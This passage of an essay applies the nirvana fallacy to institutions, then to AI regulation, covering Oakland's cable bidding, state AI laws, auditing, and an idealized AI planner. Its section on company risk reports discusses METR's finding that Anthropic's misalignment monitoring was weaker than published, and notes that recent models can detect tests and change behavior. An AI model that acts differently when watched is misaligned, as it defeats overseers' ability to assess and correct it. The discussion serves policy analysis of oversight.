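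Demsetz's license-plate example set aside "irrelevant complications" such as durable equipment and uncertainty about the future. Williamson thought these were the core of the problem. A company that loses the license-plate contract can use its presses for other work, and the new winner can adapt presses it already owns. But if a cable company loses its franchise, it can't use its network anywhere else.

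Williamson examined the contracts a city might offer. A contract that set the price for every possible future would be too complicated to write. Demsetz preferred a long contract that the parties could renegotiate when something unexpected happened, but by then the company would be installed and hard to replace. The legal scholar Richard Posner had recommended short contracts in 1972, with new bidding each time one expired. To put newcomers on an equal footing, he would have required the old company to sell its equipment to the new one, if the new one wanted it, at the original cost less depreciation.

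Williamson doubted that this would work. The old company could inflate the original cost by buying from a business it controlled, and the two sides could argue about depreciation. The newcomer might also offer much less than Posner's price, knowing that the equipment was worth little elsewhere. Experienced employees would have informal understandings with their present employer about promotion and job security, which an outsider could not easily match. A city could deal with some of these problems by auditing the accounts and arbitrating disputes, but then it would be doing much of a regulator's work. Williamson (1976) presented his analysis as a corrective to economists' general "disdain and contempt" for regulation.

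### Cable television in Oakland

To see how bidding worked in practice, Williamson studied Oakland, California, whose council passed an ordinance for cable franchises in June 1969. City staff spent months talking to companies and asking community groups what services they wanted, and in April 1970 they invited bids for a fifteen-year franchise. To make the bids comparable, they defined a basic service, System A, with twelve television channels and FM radio, and asked each company to name one monthly price for it. System B would offer additional programming, but the city put off deciding its content and price.

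The bids arrived on July 1. Focus Cable, the only local bidder, bid $1.70 a month. The next lowest bid was $3.48, and TelePrompTer, a large national operator, bid $5.95. Focus also told the city that day that the company backing it had withdrawn. Two weeks later TelePrompTer offered to finance Focus. Their agreement gave TelePrompTer an option to buy 80% of Focus for $8,000. City staff recommended the arrangement, partly because they thought the low price would bring cable to families of all incomes, and the council awarded the franchise to Focus in November 1970.

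In March 1971, Focus asked for $4.45 a month for System B, and the city agreed the next day. By November 1974, 10,361 of the 11,131 subscribers were taking both System B and the basic service, for $6.15 a month. The companies had therefore competed on the price of the basic service, which only 770 subscribers took by itself, and Focus had negotiated most of the typical bill after it had won.

Focus also fell behind on construction, which it should have finished by December 1973. It attracted fewer subscribers than it had expected and asked the city to relax the contract. Focus had originally estimated the cost of the network at $11.8 million, but now put it at $21.4 million. The city's staff put it at $18.7 million and suspected, but could not prove, that Focus was overstating what it paid for equipment.

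The staff considered four real options. They could hold Focus to the contract, but they expected lawsuits and many complaints. They could replace Focus, but they thought another company would probably offer less than Focus still promised. They did not invite bids to check. They rejected city ownership on philosophical and financial grounds. That left renegotiation, and in 1974 the council gave Focus more time, let it postpone using the second of its two cables, and raised the monthly charge for an additional outlet in a home from $0.34 to $1.70 for System A. Focus paid a penalty of $36,000 for the delay. Under the original terms it would have owed more than twenty times as much, which might have bankrupted it. Subscribers had meanwhile complained about the quality of the service, and the staff arranged for a consultant to test it because they could not assess it themselves.

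Williamson concluded that a city in this position can either accommodate the company, and so approve a monopoly, or try to control the company and in effect become a regulator. Oakland's experience fits that description well. He acknowledged that Oakland had more trouble than most cities and that a single case could not settle the question, but he thought an extreme case could still reveal problems that are hard to see in simple examples.

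A larger gap in the evidence is that Williamson did not compare Oakland with a similar city where a commission regulated the cable company from the start. His study is good evidence that competitive bidding, contrary to its supporters' hopes, did not free Oakland from supervising a monopoly, but it cannot show that cable would have arrived sooner or cost less under a commission. Oakland may even have done better than some cities. Williamson thought its procedure for awarding the franchise had some merit compared with that of New York, which had given two companies twenty-year contracts without competition.

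He still thought bidding could work for local airlines and possibly for mail delivery, because the government could own the terminals and post offices while each winner brought its own planes or trucks and sold them if it lost the next round. Later experience suggests that bidding can sometimes work for fixed networks too. London Underground invited bids for a thirty-year contract to operate, maintain and renew its electricity distribution network. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* concludes that the bidding was feasible and advantageous, and that Oakland's problems did not arise. Power lines are as hard to move as television cables, so fixed equipment alone does not make a franchise fail. Bidding may have worked better in London because London Underground was buying a service for itself, whereas Oakland's staff were guessing what thousands of households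 wanted.

American cable franchises did worse. Hazlett (2007) concludes in *Cable TV Franchises as Barriers to Video Competition* that they brought conflict and delay, failed to hold down prices, and did not make consumers better off. Congress overrode local control of cable rates in 1996. By 2007, cable companies also faced competition from satellite television, which needed no wires under the streets. Demsetz and Williamson had not included satellite among the options they compared.

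## Does the argument merely defend whatever exists?

Nobody could blame Demsetz for leaving satellite television off his list in 1968, when no household could buy it. His critics worry about reforms that people could adopt today, but that an economist might strike off the list by counting the difficulty of adopting them as a cost. Taken to its limit, this way of counting seems to justify everything:

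1. An arrangement is inefficient only if people could change it and come out ahead after paying every cost of the change.
2. Those costs include discovering a better arrangement, agreeing on it, and compensating or overcoming the people who would lose from it.
3. If a change would bring a gain even after all that, someone would already have made it.
4. Therefore every arrangement that exists is efficient, and nobody can object to one on the ground that it is inefficient.

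Demsetz's reply to Arrow relied on something like the first two steps but not the third, because he granted that a better arrangement might exist.

Suppose twenty farmers share a broken irrigation ditch. A repair would cost $1,200 and be worth $100 to each of them, or $2,000 in all. But drawing up an agreement and chasing the farmers who hope others will pay would cost another $1,000, so the farmers are better off leaving the ditch alone. Then someone brings a standard contract from the next valley that cuts the cost of organizing to $300. Repairing the ditch now costs $1,500, including organizing, and leaves the farmers $500 better off. It is hard to say whether the village was inefficient before the contract arrived or was doing the best it could without one.

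### Efficient, whatever it is

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), argued that the cost of organizing people limits what they can achieve in the same way that friction limits what an engine can do. A better contract is therefore an innovation, like a better engine. He concluded that every society is always at a Pareto-efficient point, or will reach one immediately. If a change would help someone and hurt nobody, nobody would have a reason to object, and people would make it without an economist's advice. If someone does object, that person expects to lose, so the change fails Pareto's test.

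Calabresi thought this showed that Pareto efficiency cannot guide policy, because a standard that every society meets is no help in deciding what any of them should do. He did not think it made the present state of affairs desirable. Reformers have to look for innovations in knowledge and organization, or defend changes that hurt some people by explaining why the gains to others matter more.

Economists often try to avoid that second task by asking whether the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, without requiring them to pay. Suppose that moving a road would bring fifty shopkeepers $1,000 each and cost one innkeeper $20,000. The move passes the test with $30,000 to spare, but the innkeeper is still ruined. Calabresi allowed that the move might be right, but insisted that anyone who calls it an improvement is making a moral judgment about the innkeeper. Anyone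 who compares institutions by adding up their costs and benefits makes the same kind of judgment, so comparative institutional analysis is less neutral than its users sometimes suggest.

The economist Peter Leeson, in *Logic is a harsh mistress* (2019), accepts the conclusion that Calabresi used to discredit the standard. Economists assume that people do the best they can within their constraints, and Leeson infers that every observed institution is efficient, including autocracy in Turkmenistan and communism in North Korea. He compares these institutions to steel railroad tracks. Platinum rails would be harder and more durable, but nobody calls steel rails inefficient just because builders would use platinum if it were cheap. He thinks it is equally wrong to call an autocracy inefficient just because people would replace it if that were easy.

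Leeson argues that improvement is still possible because constraints can change. If citizens keep a bad system of property rights only because they cannot easily learn that another would serve them better, an economist can help by explaining this in a book. He takes a real example from the economist Steven Cheung. Many Chinese people associated capitalism with the corruption and disorder of the late 1940s, and communism with the better years that followed. Cheung thought that Western economists, through lectures and translated books, helped to change these beliefs before and during the reforms that began around 1979. Two decades of disastrous policy presumably helped to change them too.

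The weak point in Leeson's argument is the step from individuals to institutions. Suppose a dictator's rule is worth 10 to the dictator, and ending it would be worth 100 to everyone else. The citizens would pay the dictator 20 to leave, but the dictator doubts they would keep their word afterwards, and stays. Each person may be acting sensibly, yet the country forgoes a net gain of 90. Leeson would count the lack of a trustworthy promise as one more constraint and call the result efficient. "Efficient" here means only that nobody with the power to change the arrangement has found it worthwhile to do so.

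This definition, used consistently, cannot protect any institution from reform. If the citizens found a guarantor for their promise and the dictator left, Leeson would have to call the new government efficient too. The argument defends whatever exists only when someone shows that an institution is efficient in Leeson's sense and then concludes that it is efficient in the everyday sense, and so works well enough to keep. Williamson's test of remediableness can lead to the same mistake if its users treat the cost of change as fixed. A reformer should estimate that cost and ask whether something as simple as a standard contract would reduce it.

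### A planner who knows no more than the market

Demsetz complained that critics of markets compared them with an ideal in which information was free. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, gave the strongest technical reply, because they dropped that ideal. They asked whether a government could improve on the market without fixing the imperfect information or creating the missing markets. Economists call a market constrained efficient if a government could not improve on it under those limits. Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that markets generally fail to meet even this lower standard.

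In the textbook economy, small changes in price do no harm overall, because sellers gain what buyers lose. This fails when people's choices also affect the average of something that others care about but cannot observe in each person, such as the skill of job applicants or the care taken by insured drivers. A car insurer, for instance, sets premiums based on how careful its customers are on average. A driver who takes more care reduces everyone's premium by a tiny amount and gets almost none of the benefit, so drivers take too little care.

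Greenwald and Stiglitz tested for such losses by imagining a very small tax. The government compensates every household, so that nobody is better or worse off, and then checks whether it has any money left. Starting from no tax, the change in its revenue is:

(rise in firms' profits) − (rise in what households must spend to stay as well off)

Both terms include only effects that work through averages, such as the average level of care. The tax can make people better off if the result is positive, and a subsidy can if it is negative. The market is efficient only if the result is zero, which normally requires that no tax would affect these averages.

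Their simplest example is a tax on alcohol to reduce car accidents. Suppose that each bottle people give up prevents $1 of insured damage, and that every 10 cents of tax leads them to give up 10,000 bottles. The revenue goes back to the public, so it is not a loss. A tax of 10 cents prevents $10,000 of damage, while drinkers lose only about $500, because the bottles they give up were worth barely more to them than the old price. At $1, the tax prevents $100,000 of damage and drinkers lose $50,000 in enjoyment. The net gain of $50,000 is the largest possible at any rate. At $2, the damage prevented and the enjoyment lost are both $200,000, so there is no net gain.

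This shows that a better policy exists, but not that a real government would adopt it. The government in the model only collects taxes and hands out money, and does both at no cost. If running the alcohol tax cost $60,000 a year, no rate would be worthwhile. The model also leaves out politics. Brewers might persuade legislators to set the tax at zero, or legislators short of money might set it at $3, which would leave the public $150,000 worse off even before the cost of running it. Greenwald and Stiglitz acknowledged in a footnote that, for this reason, critics might say they had not really shown that an improvement was possible.

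To make sure that nobody loses, their planner also has to know how each class of consumers behaves, though not which class any particular person belongs to, and it needs more goods to tax than there are classes. Greenwald and Stiglitz admitted that their simple prescriptions would disappear in an economy with many such problems at once. They still thought that some effects would be large enough to guide policy, and that a government could judge an alcohol tax largely by its effect on the accident rate.

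Greenwald and Stiglitz's proof does defeat one defense of markets. Economists had often suggested, without proving it, that competition would turn out to be efficient once they took the cost of information into account. After 1986, nobody could assume this. But Greenwald and Stiglitz agreed with Demsetz that information costs are as real as other costs, so they declined to call economies that have them "imperfect". They also noted that the practical question about insurance is whether insurers can monitor what their customers buy, or whether the government can more easily influence it through taxes. Their mathematics does not answer that question, which compares two real arrangements.

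### Costing only one side

Even a sound test can mislead if people apply it only to their opponents. Cole argues that Demsetz himself did this in his 1967 article on property rights, where he tried to explain why private property tends to replace common property. When hunters share a territory, each has a reason to take too many animals. They could agree on limits, but Demsetz argued that an agreement would be very hard to negotiate, because a single hunter could refuse to sign and go on hunting. He concluded that private ownership was preferable.

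Cole objects that Demsetz recommended private ownership without estimating what it would cost to move to it, though he had estimated the costs of the alternative. Someone would have to survey the territory, decide who gets the best valley, and keep the others out of it. A hunter who would refuse to agree to a hunting limit might also refuse to agree to a boundary. Cole does not claim that private property is the worse choice.

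The nirvana approach can also be reversed, so that a real government is compared with an ideal market. Suppose someone argues that a city should sell its buses because they run late, and competing companies would have to run on time to keep their passengers. The likely buyer may be a single company that would face no rival on most routes and would drop the unprofitable ones. Demsetz came close to this error when he compared actual utility commissions with a bidding scheme stripped of "irrelevant complications". People who defend markets and democracy against AI planners would make the same error if they had only textbook markets in mind.

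Coase noticed that an ideal market is often not a definite proposal. In a passage quoted in *Coase Minus the Coase Theorem* (Schlag, 2013), he asked whether a state of laissez-faire has a monetary, legal or political system, and if so, which. Nobody can say how it would perform until someone answers these questions. Cole describes how people who skip this work respond to a market failure by calling for government, then to a government failure by calling for a market, and may repeat the cycle, because each time they examine only the arrangement they already have.

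Schlag finds a less obvious bias in the Chicago school of law and economics. Its members usually advise lawmakers to leave production costs to firms but to reduce transaction costs where they can. Schlag argues that they have no way to tell these costs apart. The cost of finding a tenant is a transaction cost for a landlord, but a production cost for a letting agent, whose business is finding tenants. If a city opens a free listings website, landlords save money, agents lose business and taxpayers pay. The Chicago school would tend to say that the website helps the market work and that a steel subsidy interferes with it, although both shift costs from some people to others.

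He proposes calling such measures subsidies and asking who pays for them. The website might still be a good idea, and he expects the question to have a good practical answer in some cases. He excludes the work of Williamson and North from his criticism. An analyst can compare the total costs of two arrangements without knowing which of them are transaction costs. The distinction matters to people who want to reduce one kind of cost by law and leave the other alone.

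### Do comparisons need an ideal?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about justice. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls first worked out principles for a society whose members all comply with its rules, and expected these principles to guide reform in actual societies. Amartya Sen replied that people choosing between real options do not need a description of the perfect one, and that having it would not be enough. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain does not help anyone compare the heights of two others. The available option that most resembles the ideal is also not always the best. Someone who likes red wine best may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red.

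Sen's second point matters for Demsetz's advice to choose the arrangement that diverges least from the ideal. In the example above, a market with a tax on alcohol looks less like the textbook market than one without it, but it serves people better. Demsetz's advice is therefore safe only if "divergence" means differences in results that people care about, such as accidents and lost enjoyment, rather than how closely an institution's design matches a model.

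Defenders of ideal theory reply that any ranking needs a standard. If one school system gets better average results and another leaves fewer children behind, measuring both will not determine which is better. This is true, but a ranking does not always require a complete theory of justice. People with different views of perfect justice can agree that a country is better off without slavery or famine. They need more theory when the options are good in different ways, as the two school systems are.

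Another defense of ideals is that they help people find options they haven't considered. A town that improves its ferry a little each year may never think of a bridge. Arrow's imaginary market in every possible risk was useful in this way because it drew attention to contracts that nobody had yet written, some of which might be worth having. Even Coase granted, in a passage that Cole reproduces, that thinking about an optimal system may "suggest ways of improving the system". But he thought the general influence of such ideals had been "pernicious", because they distracted economists from the real alternatives. An ideal can do both, but the town can avoid the distraction by finding out what a bridge would cost before it sells the ferry.

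### Markets and politics do different jobs

Some comparisons go wrong because the two institutions are not rivals. Bennett (2020), in *The choice of efficiencies and the necessity of politics*, makes this objection to writers who want a constitution to protect markets from elected legislatures. These writers point out that voters have little reason to study politics, since one vote almost never decides an election, whereas shoppers live with what they buy. Bennett grants, for the sake of argument, that markets are largely efficient. But a market coordinates buyers and sellers under a set of rules, and a legislature can change those rules. We cannot work out who should write contract law by showing that shoppers choose more carefully than voters.

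A constitution also cannot avoid the problem by telling officials to pursue efficiency, because there is often more than one way to be efficient. In Bennett's example, three large power plants can produce as much electricity as ten small ones at 20% less cost, but three companies are too few for real competition. Suppose the small plants cost $100 million a year to run and competition keeps customers' bills at that level. The large plants cost $80 million, but their owners can charge $110 million. If people use the same amount of electricity either way, the large plants save $20 million, but customers pay $10 million more. Pareto's test cannot rank the two, because each is better for somebody. A regulator could try to hold down the price, but regulation has its own costs, and someone has to decide whether to attempt it.

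Adding up everyone's welfare gives a definite answer in principle, but people will disagree about the facts, and Bennett expects them to overestimate the benefits of policies that favor them. The best rules also change with technology, as they did when cars displaced railways. Detailed constitutional rules will therefore become outdated, and wording them loosely to avoid this will leave the decisions to judges. So in practice, the alternative to an elected legislature is often a court that does some of a legislature's work. Bennett complains that the critics describe democracy's faults at length but give this alternative much less attention, which is another case of the mirror-image error.

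His argument establishes less than a defender of democracy might want. He defines a legislative institution as any continuing process that gives some people the power to change the rules, and he counts autocracy as one. He offers some reasons to prefer elected legislators to experts or judges, but says that he has barely touched on that choice. He does show that people who dislike politics cannot escape it by choosing markets, since they still have to say who would set the market's rules and later revise them.

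### What remains of the warning

Demsetz's demand for evidence does favor existing institutions in one way, because they have a record and an untried alternative has only forecasts. A trial can correct this when the reform is easy to reverse. For example, a city that is unsure about an alcohol tax can introduce a small one and watch the accident rate. If it refuses the trial because there is no evidence for the tax, it is using Demsetz's argument to avoid the comparison he asked for.

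The version of his warning that withstands these objections applies to an institution's defenders as much as to its critics. Neither a flaw in an institution nor its survival is enough to settle whether it should be replaced. Anyone who recommends keeping or replacing it should compare it with a real alternative and say who would gain or lose from the choice.

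## Do proposals for regulating AI commit the fallacy?

Most proposals to regulate AI start from something that companies do badly. For example, a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and a legislator concludes that the government should license chatbots. That argument commits the nirvana fallacy unless the legislator also has reason to think a real licensing agency would do more good than harm.

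The legal scholar Jiawei Zhang argued in *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) that AI policy commits all three fallacies that Demsetz found in Arrow's paper.

### Zhang's charges

Zhang finds the "grass is always greener" fallacy in two common arguments. In one, critics show that AI makes mistakes and assume that a human overseer would make fewer. In the other, they point out that AI companies pursue profit and assume that government licensing or audits would control the risks better. They don't ask whether officials have the technical knowledge to run such schemes or could keep up with the technology.

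Zhang's example of a free lunch is Article 4 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which lists the kinds of content that AI services must not produce. Zhang reads the list as a zero-risk standard that no company can meet, and predicts that nervous companies will make their chatbots refuse harmless requests, depriving the public of useful answers. This loss is real, but Zhang does not estimate its size and assumes that Chinese officials overlooked it. They may have accepted it in order to control what chatbots say. In that case they did not mistake the rule for a free lunch, and their critics should argue that the aim is bad or the loss too great.

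Zhang cites proposals to give language models a legal duty to tell the truth as an example of the third fallacy, "the people could be different", because these proposals compare AI with a world where nobody speaks carelessly. This is a good objection to a duty never to be wrong, but a weaker one to a duty to take reasonable care, which pharmacists, for example, already have.

Even if a chatbot is wrong no more often than a person, its errors may do more harm. Suppose 1,000 pharmacists each give the wrong dose for one drug in 1,000, but for different drugs. A patient who asks a second pharmacist will probably learn of the mistake. If everyone asks the same chatbot instead, everyone who takes a certain drug may get the same wrong dose, and asking again may not help. But the developer can correct the error for everybody at once. Zhang advises policymakers to find out how AI magnifies existing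 risks before they propose rules, and in this case the answer could support either a stricter or a more relaxed rule.

Rules that require AI to explain its decisions raise a similar problem. Zhang objects that some of these rules demand more of machines than of people, whose brains are also opaque and who are good at inventing respectable reasons. But the law sometimes requires people to give reasons too. American lenders, for instance, have to explain why they rejected a credit application. Applying the same rule to a lender that uses AI is not a double standard, though demanding a complete account of the model's inner workings would be.

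A stricter rule might also make decisions worse. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, point out that more capable models tend to be harder to interpret, so the rule could push developers toward less accurate ones. Suppose a bank's best model wrongly rejects 40 of every 1,000 good borrowers, who cannot challenge a decision that nobody can explain. A simpler model wrongly rejects 60, but its decisions can be explained. The rule helps if 25 of the 60 use the explanation to win an appeal, since only 35 remain wrongly rejected, but it does harm if only 10 win, since 50 do.

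### Does Zhang make the comparison?

Zhang is less demanding of companies. The essay predicts that AI companies, "under sufficient market forces", will reduce the risks of their systems "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". The support for this is an earlier article by Zhang and a book whose subtitle refers disapprovingly to "free market mythology". The essay never compares a regulator's record on a particular risk with a company's. It compares real officials, with their ignorance and delays, with companies in a market that works well. This is the reversed form of the fallacy, as in the argument for selling the city's buses.

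Zhang claims only that self-regulation works "sometimes", especially when users can see the improvement, and does not reject any specific proposal. Visibility matters because customers will abandon a chatbot that keeps getting train times wrong, but they are unlikely to notice that it would also help a rare malicious user make a weapon. The company may lose no business over that danger. Licensing proposals are mostly about hidden dangers of this kind, and Zhang gives little reason to trust the market to address them.

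Zhang uses Google's Gemini chatbot as an example of how human intervention in AI can backfire. Google trained Gemini to be more inclusive, and it then produced pictures of a black George Washington and a woman as pope. But the people who intervened worked for a company with strong competitors, so the episode is at least as much a failure of self-regulation.

The essay is therefore useful mainly as a list of questions for anyone who proposes a rule. Its account of government's weaknesses relies partly on Guha and colleagues, who studied those weaknesses in much more detail and still recommended that the government act.

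### Four ways to regulate

Guha and colleagues examined proposals to regulate AI through disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They asked whether the technology exists to carry out each proposal and whether an agency could run it, but set aside whether Congress would pass it.

Guha and colleagues also asked whether a rule would address the harm that prompted it. In 2023, researchers at MIT reported that within an hour, chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students without scientific training and explained how to make them. Guha's team found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers, and suggested that inspecting laboratories might do more good than restricting chatbots. They were right to ask what chatbots added to existing sources, but their answer applies to the models of 2023, and the comparison would have to be repeated for today's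 far more capable ones.

Disclosure means giving the public information about an AI system. It looks cheap because the company does most of the work, but it helps only if people can understand the information, act on it and trust it. A 2020 executive order told US agencies to publish lists of the AI they used. At most half of the agencies known to use AI published one, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its face-scanning system. Food labels have a similar weakness. The Food and Drug Administration stopped testing random samples decades ago, so the accuracy of the labels depends largely on the manufacturers.

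**Registration** lets the government know who is building what. Officials first have to decide which systems to register. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to state, but smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, and companies design products to stay below thresholds. When the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made a slower one to sell there. Registered organizations may also ignore their duties. A study of clinical trials found that almost 55% of its sample had violated federal rules on reporting results. Penalties could reach thousands of dollars a day, but officials were reluctant to impose any.

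**Licensing** goes further, because a developer needs permission before acting. Regulators can crash-test a car in the kinds of accident that cars usually have, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all. Regulators would also have to decide which updates need a new license. The United States already has one working example in the FDA, which had approved 950 medical devices with AI by August 2024. Slow drug reviews have been a problem for the agency. The median review time fell from 2.8 years around 1990 to about ten months in 2018, but the agency may have saved some of that time by accepting weaker evidence. Guha and colleagues worry that licensing general-purpose models would shut out small companies and let large ones influence the rules.

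**Auditing** means checking a company's claims. New York City requires bias audits of AI used in hiring, but twice postponed enforcement while companies asked what the audits had to measure. Auditors may also lack independence. HireVue, which sells hiring software, announced that it had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have limited what the auditor examined, and readers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see the results. In randomized trials, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when the government paid them than when the companies they audited did.

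Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a shorter version for policymakers, favors two measures that would not require a much larger government. Companies would report harmful incidents, as drug makers report side effects, and outside auditors would check companies' claims under government oversight. The model for that oversight is the board Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms.

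These recommendations rest on the records of real institutions, which is the kind of evidence Demsetz wanted, but readers can still misuse it. The clinical-trial figure measures how far the law falls short of full compliance, but to judge the law we need to know how many trials would report their results without it. If only 20% would, the law would have more than doubled the share, despite the violations. Likewise, research suggests that the accounting board's inspections have improved audits, even though the board expected to find deficiencies in 40% of those it inspected in 2022. Guha and colleagues do not estimate how much harm each option would prevent, or how much harm AI would do without any of them.

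### The case for intervention

The strongest argument for regulation is that AI companies would bear only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion will earn $10 billion by releasing a new model, and its customers will gain another $20 billion. The release also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion, so the average harm is $100 billion. Even if the company were liable for all the damage, it could not pay more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss would be only $1 billion. On average, it would still gain $9 billion from a release that leaves the world as a whole $70 billion worse off.

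The usual remedies for such externalities work badly here. A bakery that wakes its neighbors can bargain with them, perhaps by offering free bread. A city can limit soot because it can measure the air and regulate everyone who pollutes it. But an AI catastrophe could cross every border and might be years away. Experts disagree about whether it will happen, and no instrument can measure how close it is. Competition also discourages restraint, because a company that slows down by itself loses customers to one that doesn't, and an engineer who resigns in protest is replaced. Developers might therefore keep up their pace even if they would all prefer to slow down together.

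Even people who usually trust markets can accept this argument if they think the danger is real. But the same features of the problem also hinder governments, so the argument does not yet support any particular law. Politicians who face an election next year have little reason to spend money on a distant danger, and no country can make rules for the rest. One alternative is to let the leading developers agree to slow down together, which competition law would normally forbid. This would use their expertise and remove the fear of being overtaken, but it would also raise prices and might leave a few companies with dangerous power.

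Supporters of a specific rule would have to estimate how much it would reduce the risk before recommending it. In the example, a license that cut the chance of disaster by a fifth would save $20 billion on average, and one that cut it by a twentieth would save $5 billion. If delays and paperwork cost $6 billion, only the first license is worth having. The estimate should allow for foreign developers who go ahead anyway, and for officials who might use the license to protect favored companies. Supporters and opponents of the rule both need these numbers, which are hard to find.

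### The options in late 2026

The United States does not license general-purpose AI models. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators. By its own terms, the order cannot be used to justify mandatory licensing. The options now are mostly company promises, voluntary federal commitments and state laws.

Company safety frameworks are the oldest of these. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised not to deploy models that could be misused to cause a catastrophe. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

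California, New York and Illinois have gone further. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's similar law, SB 315, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

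| Arrangement | Expertise | Incentives | Speed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Staff who know the models best | The company loses money by delaying a release | Can change at once | Up to the company |
| White House accord | Company staff and outside auditors | Companies hire their own auditors | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Companies write their own frameworks | Publicity, and protection for whistleblowers | Incident reports within 15 days | Law in force since January 2026 |
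| New York's RAISE Act | Companies write their own frameworks | Publicity and fines | Incident reports within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent auditors | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditors | First audits in 2028 | Law takes effect in January 2027 |

The people who know most about a model work for the company that would lose money if they found it unsafe. All five arrangements depend on these people to some extent, and differ mainly in who checks their work. New York's fines are unlikely to change the company's incentives much. The law applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that could save a large contract by hiding an incident might risk the fine, though it would have more to fear from a whistleblower or bad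 publicity.

### How well a company judges its own risks

Anthropic has let outsiders review its risk reports, so its record shows how self-assessment works under fairly good conditions. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

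In February 2026, Anthropic reported that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the public version, and METR (2026) took them into account in an updated review.

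METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

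Someone who had read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. This is a good reason to prefer audits with access to private material over disclosure alone. It is weaker evidence against voluntary arrangements, because METR made these criticisms after Anthropic voluntarily gave it access. A company with more to hide could refuse, but a law like Illinois's could require it to admit an auditor.

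The review also doesn't show that a government auditor would have done better. Part of the difficulty is that nobody has reliable methods for detecting misalignment. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect tests and change their behavior, so even full access to a model and its training records may not be enough to find misalignment. Rost rated six arrangements for overseeing technology, including the FDA, the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary commitments, on the same six questions. Rost gave the FDA's oversight of medical AI the highest rating on whether someone independent can demand explanations and impose penalties.

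That rating is encouraging for regulators, but the FDA mostly reviews narrow systems whose performance its staff can still assess. An agency built the same way might do much worse with the most advanced general-purpose models. Rost, who made all the ratings alone, acknowledges that voluntary commitments cover the most capable models and also have the weakest institutional design, so the comparison cannot show whether the models' capability or the weak design makes oversight harder.

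### Early evidence on the state laws

There is no evidence yet on whether the state laws reduce harm. New York's and Illinois's have not taken effect. California's has been in force for less than a year, and as late as September 2026 Stanford HAI published a paper in which Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan advised the state on how to implement it. Nobody has shown whether companies report the incidents they should, or whether having to publish a framework makes them more careful.

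California could begin to find out by listing incidents revealed by other sources, such as journalists or whistleblowers, and checking how many the companies had reported on time. Before its first audits in 2028, Illinois could arrange to pay some auditors from a common fund and let companies pay the others, then compare their findings, as researchers did with pollution audits. Few developers are large enough to audit, so the result would be rough, but it would help other states decide whether to copy the law.

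## What does the idealized AI planner assume?

Under the laws and audits discussed so far, people would supervise AI. Some people want an AI to govern instead, and they usually imagine the idealized AI planner.

### The case for an AI planner

The online commenter who asked why anyone would bind a benevolent overlord with rules argued that people want fixed rules for two reasons. They distrust officials, and they want to know in advance what the law permits. On this view, a benevolent superintelligence would remove both reasons. It could let a parent break the speed limit to drive a choking child to hospital on an empty road at 3 a.m., and anyone unsure whether a plan was allowed could ask it. Some rights would also lose their purpose. Many people defend the right to publish falsehoods mainly because they fear what officials would ban next, and they would have nothing to fear from a censor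 that always judged correctly what to ban.

The economist Pierre Lemieux uses public choice theory to raise a similar question. In a 2024 EconLog post, he asks why a country should not replace its whole government with a robot, which would probably keep to a budget better. Citizens might be able to control the robot only by training it at the start, perhaps with a constitution, or by unplugging it later. But he argues that the typical citizen has no influence on the state now.

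Lemieux does not recommend the robot. He thinks it could hardly reproduce the main advantage of democracy, which is that voters can vote out politicians who harm most of them. He also thinks that market prices carry more information than any political process. He cites a now outdated remark that AI was dumber than a cat, but his point about elections does not depend on it. Even if no single vote matters, a government that angers 5% of voters may lose office, and ministers act with that in mind. Citizens would be slower to unplug a robot that runs the hospitals and pays the pensions than to vote out a minister, because unplugging it would be much more drastic.

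### Six assumptions

The idealized planner combines at least six assumptions. Anyone who relies on them without evidence risks committing one of the fallacies that Demsetz found in Arrow's paper.

| Assumption | Fallacy | What a real planner would have |
|---|---|---|
| It has the knowledge it needs | Free lunch | Late and incomplete reports, some from people who gain by misreporting |
| Its aims are good | The grass is always greener | Aims that a developer chose, trained in imperfectly and tested briefly |
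| Its aims stay good | The grass is always greener | Frequent new versions, any of which might behave differently |
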